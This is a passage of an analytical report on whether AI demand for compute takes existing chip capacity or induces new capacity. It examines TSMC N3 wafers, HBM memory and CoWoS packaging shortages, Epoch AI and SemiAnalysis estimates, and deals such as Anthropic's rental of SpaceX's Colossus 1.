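# Does AI Demand for Compute Take Existing Chip Capacity or Cause New Capacity to Be Built?

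## What is the difference between taking existing chips and causing new ones to be made?

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers train and run their models in data centres filled with hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The industry calls the calculating power of these chips "compute". Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a new factory takes years to build, so a developer that buys more compute may leave less for others. The purchase may instead lead a manufacturer to add capacity, leaving the world with more chips than it would otherwise have had. The balance between these outcomes affects how fast AI can grow and how much difference one company makes by entering or leaving the market.

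A developer might decide in December 2026 that it needs another gigawatt of compute, meaning the AI chips that a data centre drawing a gigawatt of electrical power can run. For scale, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* gives its capacity as more than 300 megawatts, with over 220,000 chips from NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips. At that ratio, a gigawatt would run roughly 730,000 chips, though newer chips draw more power each, so the number would be lower. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion.

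The developer has five places to look, here in order of delay:

1. **Chips already running for someone else.** It rents or buys them where they stand.
2. **Chips that someone else has ordered.** It outbids that customer, or persuades the seller to change the order of the queue.
3. **Wafers planned for another product.** A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once. The factory prints AI processors on it instead of, say, phone processors.
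4. **New machines in an existing factory.** The manufacturer squeezes more output from a building it already has.
5. **A new factory.**

### Chips that already exist

Anthropic needed chips quickly because it had underestimated its own growth. *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told developers the company had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter of 2026 they grew at an eightyfold annual rate. No factory could increase production that quickly, but SpaceX could hand over Colossus 1 within the month.

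Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity there and at a newer site, Colossus 2. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026). Getting capacity this quickly is expensive. Cape Fear Advisors, an advisory newsletter, compared contracts from several data-centre builders and put commitments of three to six months at about $40 million per megawatt per year, compared with roughly $10 million to $19 million for five-year commitments.

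Whether the deal deprived anyone else of compute is less clear. SpaceX described it as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relayed a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had little use for the site because connection delays and mismatched chips made it hard to link to the company's other data centres. If the chips really were idle, Anthropic at first took no compute from anyone else. By November, however, SpaceX was earning more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, while Musk sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. By then, Anthropic and Google do seem to have been using compute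 that SpaceX could have used itself.

A buyer who cannot find running chips can try to get chips that are still on order, where it is clearer that one buyer displaces another. In December 2025 President Trump approved exports to China of the H200, an NVIDIA chip. According to TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), additional Chinese demand in a market short of supply "competes directly with existing customers" and might let NVIDIA raise its prices. The same would be true of demand from any other new buyer with money.

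### Who makes an AI chip

The remaining options lie with NVIDIA's suppliers. NVIDIA designs chips but owns no chip factories. In its annual filing for fiscal 2026, it lists TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea as makers of its wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its sources of memory. Contractors such as Hon Hai then assemble and test the products. Google and Amazon, which also design AI chips, rely on much the same suppliers.

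A foundry is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, as TSMC does, and its factories are called fabs. Foundries and memory makers buy their machines from toolmakers. One toolmaker, ASML of the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips (Akimitsu 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

An AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one unit. The processor does the arithmetic, but it has to fetch huge quantities of numbers from memory, and ordinary working memory, or DRAM, cannot deliver them fast enough. Memory makers therefore stack DRAM into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits right beside the processor. Advanced packaging joins the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that TSMC's method, CoWoS, places both on a thin layer of silicon wiring because conventional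 packaging cannot fit enough connections.

None of these parts is of any use alone. Suppose each chip needs one processor, eight stacks of HBM and one place on a packaging line. With P processors, H stacks and C packaging places, the number of finished chips is

min(P, H/8, C).

Suppose the industry can make a million processors and 6.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and can package 900,000 chips. If each chip needs eight stacks, there is only enough memory to finish 800,000 chips. Doubling the output of processors would not increase that number.

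TSMC makes processors for both phones and AI. TrendForce reported that market observers believe NVIDIA is now TSMC's largest customer and Apple is another large one. Epoch AI, a research group, judges that AI chip designers could have won more processor wafers in 2024 and 2025 by outbidding other customers, without waiting for new capacity. But a wafer diverted from phones yields working AI chips only if high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging are also available.

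Capacity can be hard to move even between two AI chips. In early 2026 NVIDIA stopped producing the H200 and moved that chip's capacity at TSMC to its next generation, Vera Rubin, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts H200 Production on China Uncertainty* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story. TSMC makes the two chips on different nodes, or generations of manufacturing process, with the H200 on a 4-nanometre node and Rubin on a 3-nanometre one. So packaging capacity was probably easier to move than the wafer lines.

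Once there is no existing capacity left to divert, manufacturers have to add capacity to make more chips. If a fab has free space in its cleanroom, the dust-free area where the machines stand, the manufacturer can install more machines there. Otherwise, it needs a new building. To speed up expansion, major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and EUV machines at SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI.

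### Reallocation and induced capacity

*Reallocation* means meeting new demand with chips or factory output that another user would have had. *Induced capacity* is chip output that exists only because the new demand led someone to build for it. Both terms depend on what would have happened without the purchase. If a developer buys 100 chips and total output is 30 higher as a result, then 30 chips count as induced capacity and 70 as reallocation, regardless of which factory made each chip.

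As a first approximation, chips already running, chips on order and diverted wafers are reallocation, while new machines and new fabs are induced capacity. The approximation fails when the manufacturer would have built the new capacity anyway. For example, if TSMC was already going to build a fab to fill other customers' orders, a developer that buys the fab's output takes it from another customer and induces no new capacity, even though the fab is new.

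It can be very hard to tell from outside whether a purchase takes existing chips or causes new ones to be made. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for multiple gigawatts of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, starting in 2027, and described it as its largest compute commitment to date. That leaves little time for construction, so the early deliveries will probably come from capacity that suppliers had already planned. Later deliveries may come from capacity built because of the contract. The announcement doesn't show which deliveries are which, and probably nobody at Anthropic knows either, since companies several steps up the supply chain decide whether to build.

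Reallocating existing chips can also induce new capacity, because a customer who loses chips usually still wants them. SpaceX moved its own training work to Colossus 2 when it rented out Colossus 1. If it now orders more chips for Colossus 2, its order delays someone else's. The displacement passes from buyer to buyer until one gives up or a manufacturer responds to the queue and the prices by building more capacity.

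A single purchase can take existing chips at first and cause new ones to be made later, because fabs take years to build. Suppose a developer signs a five-year contract for a steady supply of chips. The chips delivered in the last weeks of 2026, and for some time after, are all reallocated from other customers, because nobody can finish a fab by then. But the contract gives suppliers a reason to install more machines and to begin a fab that opens in, say, 2029. From then on, total output is higher than it would have been, so the customers who lost out can get their supply back, and the developer's purchase may be mostly induced capacity.

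This second stage is not automatic, because a memory maker can't plan a factory around a rental that either side may cancel in 90 days. Some buyers make firmer commitments. NVIDIA discloses that in periods of growth it may place non-cancellable orders ahead of its usual lead times, pay premiums, or put down deposits to secure capacity. Buyers could afford to go much further. Patel and Dean (2025), in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, calculate that NVIDIA's earnings from 2025 alone would cover three years of TSMC's spending on buildings and machines. They see the problem as a lack of foresight. Even the data centres for 2030 need plans by 2028, and for several years the buyers of compute have wanted more than they had planned for.

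### Training models and running them

A developer uses its chips mainly for training and inference. In training, the chips run vast amounts of text and other data through a model and adjust its internal numbers until its output improves. Inference is running the finished model, which takes compute every time a user sends a request. If a company announces only that it has secured a gigawatt of capacity, readers can't tell how much of it will go to training.

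Training and inference draw largely on the same hardware. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on the same mix of Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's processors, and NVIDIA sells one platform for both purposes. A developer can therefore reallocate its existing chips from serving customers to training, or the reverse, without buying more. Buying chips for one use can also free chips for the other. The Deep Dive reported that the chips at Colossus 1 were to go mainly to inference for Claude's subscribers. That may well have freed other chips for training.

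Chips are only partly interchangeable between training and inference. The first and largest phase of training works best on one big block of closely connected chips, whereas inference copes better with scattered or mixed ones. That would explain how Colossus 1 could frustrate SpaceX and still suit Anthropic. Some hardware is also becoming more specialised. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) introduces the Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator for agents that must respond with very little delay. But training and inference are also becoming more alike. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and as Patel and Dean point out, those attempts require a great deal of inference.

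### Why forecasters care

Many forecasts of AI progress rest on a forecast of training compute, which has to start from the number of chips in the world. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from 2024, divided the expected stock of chips among competing laboratories, and between training and serving models. It estimated that the largest possible training run by 2030 would use about 9 × 10^29 arithmetic operations. Its estimate of the chips available for that run spanned a factor of twenty, from 20 million to 400 million NVIDIA H100 equivalents.

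A small identity shows where reallocation and induced capacity enter. Write the AI compute that the industry produces in a year as

C = W × s × e,

where W is the total output of advanced wafers, s is the share that goes to AI, and e is the compute that each AI wafer yields. Induced capacity raises W. Reallocation from other products raises s. Better chip designs and processes raise e.

The share s can rise fairly quickly, but it can't pass one. If AI began with a tenth of the wafers, its share could double only three times, to 80%. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. A rising share could supply all of that growth for only a little over two years. But some of the growth comes from better chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments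 of TPUs rose by about 65% in number and doubled in computing power, so the average chip was about a fifth more powerful.

Total output W has no such ceiling in view, but it can grow only as fast as new fabs are built. Extrapolating from a burst of growth fed by reallocation will overestimate later growth, once little capacity is left to take from phones and computers, while counting only new fabs will underestimate growth over the next year or two. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) gives a reason to expect growth from new construction to slow further. Larger build-outs take longer to go from decision to usable product, and investors facing uncertain returns prefer to go one step at a time.

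## How scarce are advanced chips, and which component runs out first?

A finished AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging, and the scarcest of these limits how many chips can be made. If it has many other users, AI companies can get more by outbidding them, but if AI companies already take nearly all of it, they have to wait for someone to make more.

Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips, NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon, together used more than 90% of the world's supply of HBM and of CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Logic chips calculate rather than store data, and "advanced" here means wafers from the 3-nanometre to 5-nanometre nodes, which all four companies use for their AI processors. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment used much of the remaining advanced logic.

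### How Epoch AI made the estimate

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic chips, and it reports how much of its revenue comes from each node. Epoch AI divided that revenue by an estimated price per wafer to estimate how many wafers TSMC sold. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned about $8 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At $20,000 each, that comes to 400,000 wafers, or about 445,000 worldwide after adding other manufacturers. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, put TSMC's shipments that quarter at 385,000, reasonably close to the 400,000 estimate.

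Epoch AI measured HBM supply in dollars, starting from memory maker Micron's figure of about $35 billion for the whole market in 2025. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI took analysts' figures for the end of each year and assumed steady growth in between.

Next it estimated how much the four designers used. It worked out the number of AI chips from the companies' revenue and likely prices, added chips that were finished or half-finished but not yet sold, and multiplied by what each chip requires. For logic the sum is

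wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield).

A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and yield is the fraction of dies that work. Suppose a designer sells a million chips with one die each, a wafer holds 60 dies, 70% of the dies work, and 95% of those survive packaging. The designer then needs about 25,000 wafers.

Chips use factory capacity months before they are sold, which complicates the comparison. Epoch AI assumed that TSMC made the processors about 16 weeks before a chip shipped and packaged them about 8 weeks before. It therefore compared chips shipped in 2025 with wafers TSMC made from roughly September 2024 to August 2025.

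Many of these inputs are educated guesses, so Epoch AI gave each one a low, a likely and a high value. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picked random values from those ranges and recalculated the shares. Epoch AI reported the median result and a range that contained 90% of the results.

Epoch AI later revised the method, tracking each quarter separately and shortening the assumed delay for processors to ten weeks. The shares for 2025 changed only a little:

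| Component | First estimate | Revised estimate | How Epoch AI measured total supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | over 90% | about 87% | analysts' figures for capacity |
| HBM | over 90% | about 90% | market size in dollars |
| Advanced logic | about 12% | about 10% | TSMC's revenue divided by wafer price |

When Epoch AI launched its online explorer of these data in May 2026, it gave another figure for packaging, roughly 80–85%, which describes the period after TSMC's expansion. The four designers used 99% of packaging capacity in the first quarter of 2025, then 83%, 86% and 84% in the next three quarters as TSMC added lines, an average of about 87% for the year.

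The original figure of over 90% came from comparing the year's chips with 580,000 to 625,000 packaging wafers from a shifted window, which began in late 2024, when TSMC had less capacity. The revised figures imply a total of about 645,000 wafers for the calendar year, of which the designers used about 560,000. That would be about 93% of the smaller total. So the three numbers are compatible, and 80–85% is the best guide to the position at the end of 2025.

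The estimates have weaknesses. Companies report revenue for whole divisions, so Epoch AI had to infer how many of each chip they sold. Yields are mostly trade secrets. NVIDIA divided its $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026 into raw materials, unfinished products and finished products, but didn't say how much of the raw material was memory or how many of the unfinished products were still bare processors. In many of the random draws for the first quarter of 2025, the four designers used more packaging than existed.

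Outside estimates are mostly close to Epoch AI's. TrendForce put NVIDIA's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, while Epoch AI put it at 69%. The largest gap is for Google's chips, where JP Morgan estimated packaging use at 96,000 wafers and Epoch AI estimated 81,000, though JP Morgan may have included some other companies' chips. Errors of that size could change a share by a few percentage points, which is too little to explain the difference between 12% and 90%.

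### What the shares mean

Taking the rest of a component's supply would give AI companies only 11% more if they already use 90% of it, but about eight times as much if they use 12%. AI companies were not going to take all of the phone makers' wafers, but in 2025 they could get much more logic by paying more for it. They could get more packaging and HBM only as fast as manufacturers added capacity.

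A high share doesn't prove there is a shortage, though. Epoch AI measured AI's share of HBM against sales, and manufacturers sell HBM almost entirely for AI chips, so the share would be high even if half the machines that make it were idle. It measured packaging against capacity, so idle lines do lower that share. The four designers didn't use 16% of packaging capacity at the end of 2025. Some of that may have been idle, and the rest may have gone to designers that Epoch AI doesn't track. A low share doesn't prove there is spare capacity either, since TSMC's advanced logic lines were already busy in 2025, mostly making chips for other customers.

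The figure for HBM also makes supply look more fixed than it is, because memory makers can use the same wafers for HBM or ordinary DRAM. Figures in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, put HBM at about 9% of DRAM demand in 2026, measured in bits, so there is a lot of ordinary DRAM capacity that could be switched to HBM. But each bit of HBM takes up about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM. And by early 2026 ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable as HBM, so memory makers had little reason to switch unless AI companies paid more.

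### From packaging to memory to wafers

The scarcest component has changed about once a year. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging, when the four designers were using 98% and then 99% of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC responded by expanding from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 at the end of 2025, and the shortage eased.

Memory then became scarcer, largely because each chip needed more of it. NVIDIA's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, carries 80 gigabytes of HBM, while the B300, its main product by late 2025, carries 288. NVIDIA's use of HBM nearly tripled in 2025, from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the market only doubled. Export controls had cut off most Chinese buyers, which freed some supply for American ones. Even so, the four designers' share of the world's HBM rose from 64% in the last quarter of 2024 to 97% in the last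 quarter of 2025, so they could get very little more by outbidding other buyers.

In 2026 the shortage spread to processor wafers. Until then, TSMC made most AI processors on its 5-nanometre family of processes and used its 3-nanometre family, N3, mainly for phone and computer chips from Apple, Qualcomm and others. NVIDIA's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3, which all use N3, arrived within about a year of one another. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

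Epoch AI's 12% and SemiAnalysis's 60% measure different things, so the gap between them is not one year's growth. Epoch AI counted only the AI chips of four designers, as a share of all 3 to 5 nanometre wafers. SemiAnalysis counted N3 alone, and included the ordinary processors and networking chips that go into AI data centres. Much of the change comes from AI companies moving from one node, where they were already large customers, to another.

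Still, the change makes logic much less flexible than it was in 2025. Taking everyone else's N3 wafers would increase AI companies' supply by at most two-thirds if they already had 60% of the node, but by only about a sixth if they had 86%. Some phone makers were going to move to N2, the next node, anyway, but Chiam and colleagues think the shortage is making them move sooner.

TSMC can't install more N3 machines because it has run out of cleanroom space. It was slow to see the demand coming. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's yearly capital expenditure didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. In the meantime, it is getting more output from its existing lines. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 to run at more than 100% of capacity in the second half of 2026, which is possible because "capacity" is a nominal figure and TSMC can move some production steps to other fabs. They expected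 supply to fall short of demand for about two years.

N3 output rose from about 133,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, to as many as 175,000 in June, according to Sohail (2026), *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*. N3 brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter, up from 30% in the second, according to the transcript in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*. TSMC's total revenue rose by 16% between those quarters, so its N3 sales must have grown by more than 25%.

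TSMC has also decided to build another N3 fab in Tainan, but it won't start volume production until the first half of 2028. A fab in Arizona should start in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned. Neither will add much in 2027, so SemiAnalysis's supply estimate for that year is probably still about right.

### Can the sellers be believed?

Manufacturers describe a severe shortage. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in June 2026 that demand had outstripped supply and that "restrictions are everywhere" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In October, TSMC said it expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*).

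The memory maker SK Hynix said in October that it had in effect sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029, and that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). It expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027 and is still receiving requests for more (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*).

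All these companies gain from talk of a shortage, which helps them raise prices, hurries customers into signing contracts and pleases shareholders. SK Hynix's shares closed almost 11% higher on the day of its announcement. Investors also needed some reassurance after Asian chip stocks fell sharply in mid-October over calls to slow AI development and doubts that AI companies could keep paying for their data centres.

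The wording of these statements isn't a reliable measure either. In June Wei called supply "a little bit tight". Six weeks later, in *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei called the gap "very big". An analyst on that call assumed that demand for N3 and newer nodes was 30% to 50% above supply and asked whether the true figure was higher, but Wei declined to give a number. In October TSMC said that 2027 would be tighter. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that TSMC also said it couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests.

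Unfilled orders probably overstate the shortage. If a cloud company is planning one data centre and hasn't decided between NVIDIA's chips and AMD's, both designers may ask TSMC for the wafers. TSMC then has two sincere requests for the same data centre. Wei said in July that each customer is telling the truth, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth." TSMC therefore discounts the total and checks the progress of data centres to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

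Customers' requests to SK Hynix for double what it can supply should be discounted similarly, as should the claim that it is "sold out through 2029". Signed contracts, backed by deposits, cover a little over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. The rest of the claim depends on volumes it is still discussing with customers.

Prices are better evidence, since buyers have to pay them. SK Hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit, and its revenue was more than four times that of a year earlier. Samsung's chip division, which makes nearly all its money from memory, kept about 72%. Memory makers could hardly charge that much if customers could buy elsewhere. But these profits come from all kinds of memory, so they show that DRAM in general is scarce but not how scarce HBM is.

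Wafer prices are a poor measure of how scarce wafers are. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June that the company would keep its prices stable even though it wouldn't be able to meet demand for a long time (Morales 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*). In July he said customers couldn't survive the fourfold or fivefold price increases TSMC might like to make. So TSMC allocates its wafers among customers instead of selling them to the highest bidder. Its operating margin of about 59% in the third quarter was well below SK Hynix's, but that doesn't mean wafers were easier to get than memory.

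TSMC's spending plans are better evidence of how scarce wafers are than its statements about demand. In July it raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 to $60–64 billion, from $52–56 billion in January. TSMC would be unlikely to spend that much if it were only exaggerating demand, though Wei acknowledged that part of the increase was due to higher machine prices.

Some of TSMC's statements also go against its own interest. Wei said that most of its older nodes were not in short supply, except those that make a few products, such as power-management chips for data centres. He also welcomed a rival packaging technology from Intel, because TSMC's own packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth.

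Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that TSMC's customers were turning to other foundries and packaging firms. Samsung, long a distant rival to TSMC in making other companies' chips, expects its lines at 8 nanometres and below to run at over 100% of capacity.

This is good evidence that both memory and advanced wafers are in short supply, but the evidence on the size of the shortage is much weaker.

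### Is memory or N3 the tighter limit?

Chiam and colleagues argued in March 2026 that wafers had become the main limit, followed by memory. They thought packaging was becoming less of a constraint, partly because TSMC plans its packaging capacity around its N3 output and has no reason to build more than that output needs.

TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) identifies HBM as the limiting component instead. It cites TrendForce's estimate that the CoWoS shortfall would shrink from about 20% to 10% during 2026, and argues that waiting times for AI chips have not improved because NVIDIA accepts only HBM that it has certified for each generation of chip. That doesn't seem quite right, because NVIDIA had certified all three HBM makers for Rubin by June. Certification can therefore explain each maker's share of orders but not the overall HBM shortage. A shortage of N3 wafers would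 explain just as well why waiting times stayed long even as the CoWoS shortfall shrank.

Changes in customers' designs are better evidence that HBM runs out first. SK Hynix said in October that some customers were choosing shorter memory stacks to build more AI chips from a limited supply, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. With 96 layers of DRAM, a manufacturer can make eight twelve-layer stacks or twelve eight-layer stacks. The extra stacks help a customer only if it has processors and packaging for them. If processor wafers were its tighter limit, it would be better off keeping the taller stacks and selling a more capable chip.

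This is SK Hynix's own account, and there may be another reason for the change. Press reports named NVIDIA as the customer and said it had also relaxed its speed requirement. Chiam and colleagues had already noted in March that memory makers were struggling to reach the speeds NVIDIA wanted at an acceptable yield. Even if speed was a reason for the change, the problem would still be with memory rather than wafers.

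TSMC's statements don't clearly support either side. In July Wei said that packaging was holding customers back, four months after SemiAnalysis had described it as easing. Both may be right, because a shortfall that is shrinking from 20% to 10% still holds customers back. In October 2025, when memory looked like the main problem, TSMC had also described its wafer and packaging capacity for AI as very tight, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

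Inventories of unfinished parts would show whether HBM or processor wafers run out first, because the more plentiful part would pile up. But the companies don't publish their inventories in that much detail, and the answer may well differ between NVIDIA, Google and Amazon.

HBM looks like a slightly tighter limit than N3 at the end of 2026. The main evidence is that customers are redesigning products to use less HBM in each chip. N3 could become the tighter limit in 2027.

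## How much output can move to AI from phones, computers and other uses?

Phones, computers and ordinary servers still use a lot of DRAM and a sizable share of N3 output, and AI companies can outbid other buyers for some of it. How much more AI could gain depends mainly on how much of the output it already uses.

### The ceiling on reallocation

Suppose fabs make a fixed number of wafers, W, and AI already uses a share s of them. AI then has sW wafers. If every other user gave up everything, AI would have all W, so its supply would grow by a factor of at most

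W ÷ sW = 1/s.

If the other users hold on to a share f, the factor is only (1 − f)/s.

The computing power of AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If AI's current share of chip output is s, reallocation alone could sustain that pace for ln(1/s) ÷ ln(2.5) years. Better chip designs would extend that period a little.

| AI's share | What the share covers | Largest possible gain | Time at 2.5 times a year |
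|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | AI chips of four designers, all 3 to 5 nanometre wafers, 2025 | 8.3 times | 2 years 4 months |
| 60% | all AI data-centre chips, N3 only, 2026 | 1.7 times | 7 months |
| 86% | all AI data-centre chips, N3 only, 2027 | 1.2 times | 2 months |

The first row isn't comparable with the other two, because it covers a wider group of nodes and fewer kinds of chip. AI companies also couldn't realistically have achieved the eightfold gain. A chip designed for N3 can't be made on a 5-nanometre line, so they would have needed designs for every node in the group, and eight times as much memory and packaging.

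### Wafers from phones

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues estimated that phone chips would use about 437,000 N3 wafers that year. Moving 5% of those wafers to AI would be enough for about 0.1 million more NVIDIA Rubin chips or 0.3 million more Google TPU v7s. Moving 25% would be enough for about 0.7 million Rubins or 1.5 million TPUs. (The 0.1 million is presumably 0.14 million rounded down.) Both scenarios assume there is also enough memory and packaging for the extra chips.

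Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from the same month, that a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 N3 wafers. At that rate, the 25% scenario would free enough wafers for about 2 gigawatts, and the 5% scenario enough for about 0.4. Patel expected the United States to add roughly 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026, so a quarter of the phone industry's N3 wafers would increase that addition by about a tenth.

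Phone sales fell sharply in 2026, but this probably freed few N3 wafers. N3 is used for expensive devices, such as iPhones, Macs and phones with Qualcomm's best processors, while most of the phones that people stopped buying were cheap ones with processors made on older nodes.

TSMC also has reasons not to meet all the demand for AI chips. According to Patel, it would rather give Amazon wafers for Graviton, an ordinary processor, than for the AI chip Trainium, because it expects steadier demand for ordinary processors. When Google asked for many more wafers in late 2025, TSMC offered perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026 and turned the discussion to 2027. Apple tends to order about 10% more than it needs and cut back during the year, so TSMC could trim Apple's allocation without eliminating it. Patel pieced some of this together from data on orders and calls it "the narrative I've spun myself".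 If it's roughly right, TSMC can move about 5% to 10% of a node's output to AI within a year.

Larger shifts happen from one year to the next, as phone makers move to N2. In 2026 this takes almost no usable capacity from AI companies. N2 is used mostly for phone chips, largely Apple's, and designers need more than a year to prepare an AI chip for a new node. Apple's move therefore frees N3 wafers without using N2 wafers that AI companies were ready for. This will change after 2026. Patel expects Apple's share of N2 to fall to about half in 2027 and then drop quickly, and expects an AI chip to be the first product on A16, a later version of N2.

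### How much ordinary memory it takes to make HBM

Chiam and colleagues expected HBM's wafer area per bit to rise from about three times that of ordinary DRAM to nearly four times with HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon also puts the ratio at three or four times in Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*.

The extra area comes from the way manufacturers build HBM. They thin the DRAM dies, stack eight or twelve of them, and run thousands of vertical connections through the stack. Those connections and the circuits for a very wide link to the processor take up space that could have stored data. Stacking also wastes working dies, since one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of twelve layers has a 98% chance of surviving, about 78% of the stacks will work.

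In return, the processor gets its data much faster. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second, for a total of about 2.5 terabytes a second. Patel calculates that DDR5, the ordinary DRAM in computers, could deliver only 64 to 128 gigabytes a second through the same length of chip edge, which is 20 to 40 times less.

If AI companies used ordinary DRAM, which is slower, they would get three or four times as many bits from each wafer. But the processors would spend most of their time waiting for data, which would waste N3 wafers to save DRAM wafers. Patel also doubts that customers want slower service. Patel estimates that Anthropic could already cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model by a factor of four or five by running it at half speed, but hadn't done so because customers with valuable work want it done soon.

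So the memory for more AI chips has to come mostly from wafers that now make ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues calculated how many bits would be released if consumer device shipments fell. Their figures imply that consumer devices use about 28% of all DRAM and that HBM demand in 2026 is about 35 billion gigabits. The last two columns below show the released bits divided by three or four, because HBM needs more wafer area per bit.

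| Fall in consumer shipments | DRAM released (billion gigabits) | Share of all DRAM demand | Extra HBM at 3 to 1 | Extra HBM at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1 | 3% | 11% | 8% |
| 25% | 27.7 | 7% | 27% | 20% |
| 50% | 55.4 | 14% | 53% | 40% |

Chiam and colleagues describe the bits from a 25% fall as nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. That's true of the bits, but it makes the prospect look three or four times better than it is, because an ordinary bit doesn't become an HBM bit. At four to one, even if people stopped buying phones and computers altogether, HBM supply would rise by only about 80%. (In the interview Patel says that consumer devices use more than half of all memory. That's hard to square with the 28% in his firm's own scenarios, unless he was including flash storage.)

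Memory is less of an obstacle for a modest number of chips. A quarter of the phone industry's N3 wafers would make 0.7 million Rubins. Each Rubin carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, and every two share a Vera processor with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. If HBM takes four times as much wafer area per gigabit as ordinary DRAM, the Rubins' HBM would take the area of about 6.5 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM. The Vera processors would need another 4.3 billion, bringing the total to about 10% of what consumer devices use. A 10% fall in consumer memory use would therefore free enough memory for the Rubins made from those wafers, if all of it went to them.

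Not all the memory freed by falling consumer demand would go to AI servers. Chiam and colleagues expected demand from servers of all kinds to grow by more than consumer demand fell. They also thought memory makers had already planned for consumer shipments to drop by 10% to 15%, in which case other buyers had already claimed that memory.

Memory makers also need a reason to choose HBM over ordinary DRAM. If HBM takes r times the wafer area, it must sell for r times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue per wafer. Patel put ordinary DRAM at roughly $12 a gigabyte in March, or $1.50 a gigabit, so HBM would have to sell for $4.50 to $6 a gigabit. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), and ordinary DRAM has become more expensive since March. At those prices a memory maker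 would usually earn more from a wafer of ordinary DRAM, though it may still make HBM to keep an important customer.

### What happened to phones and computers in 2026

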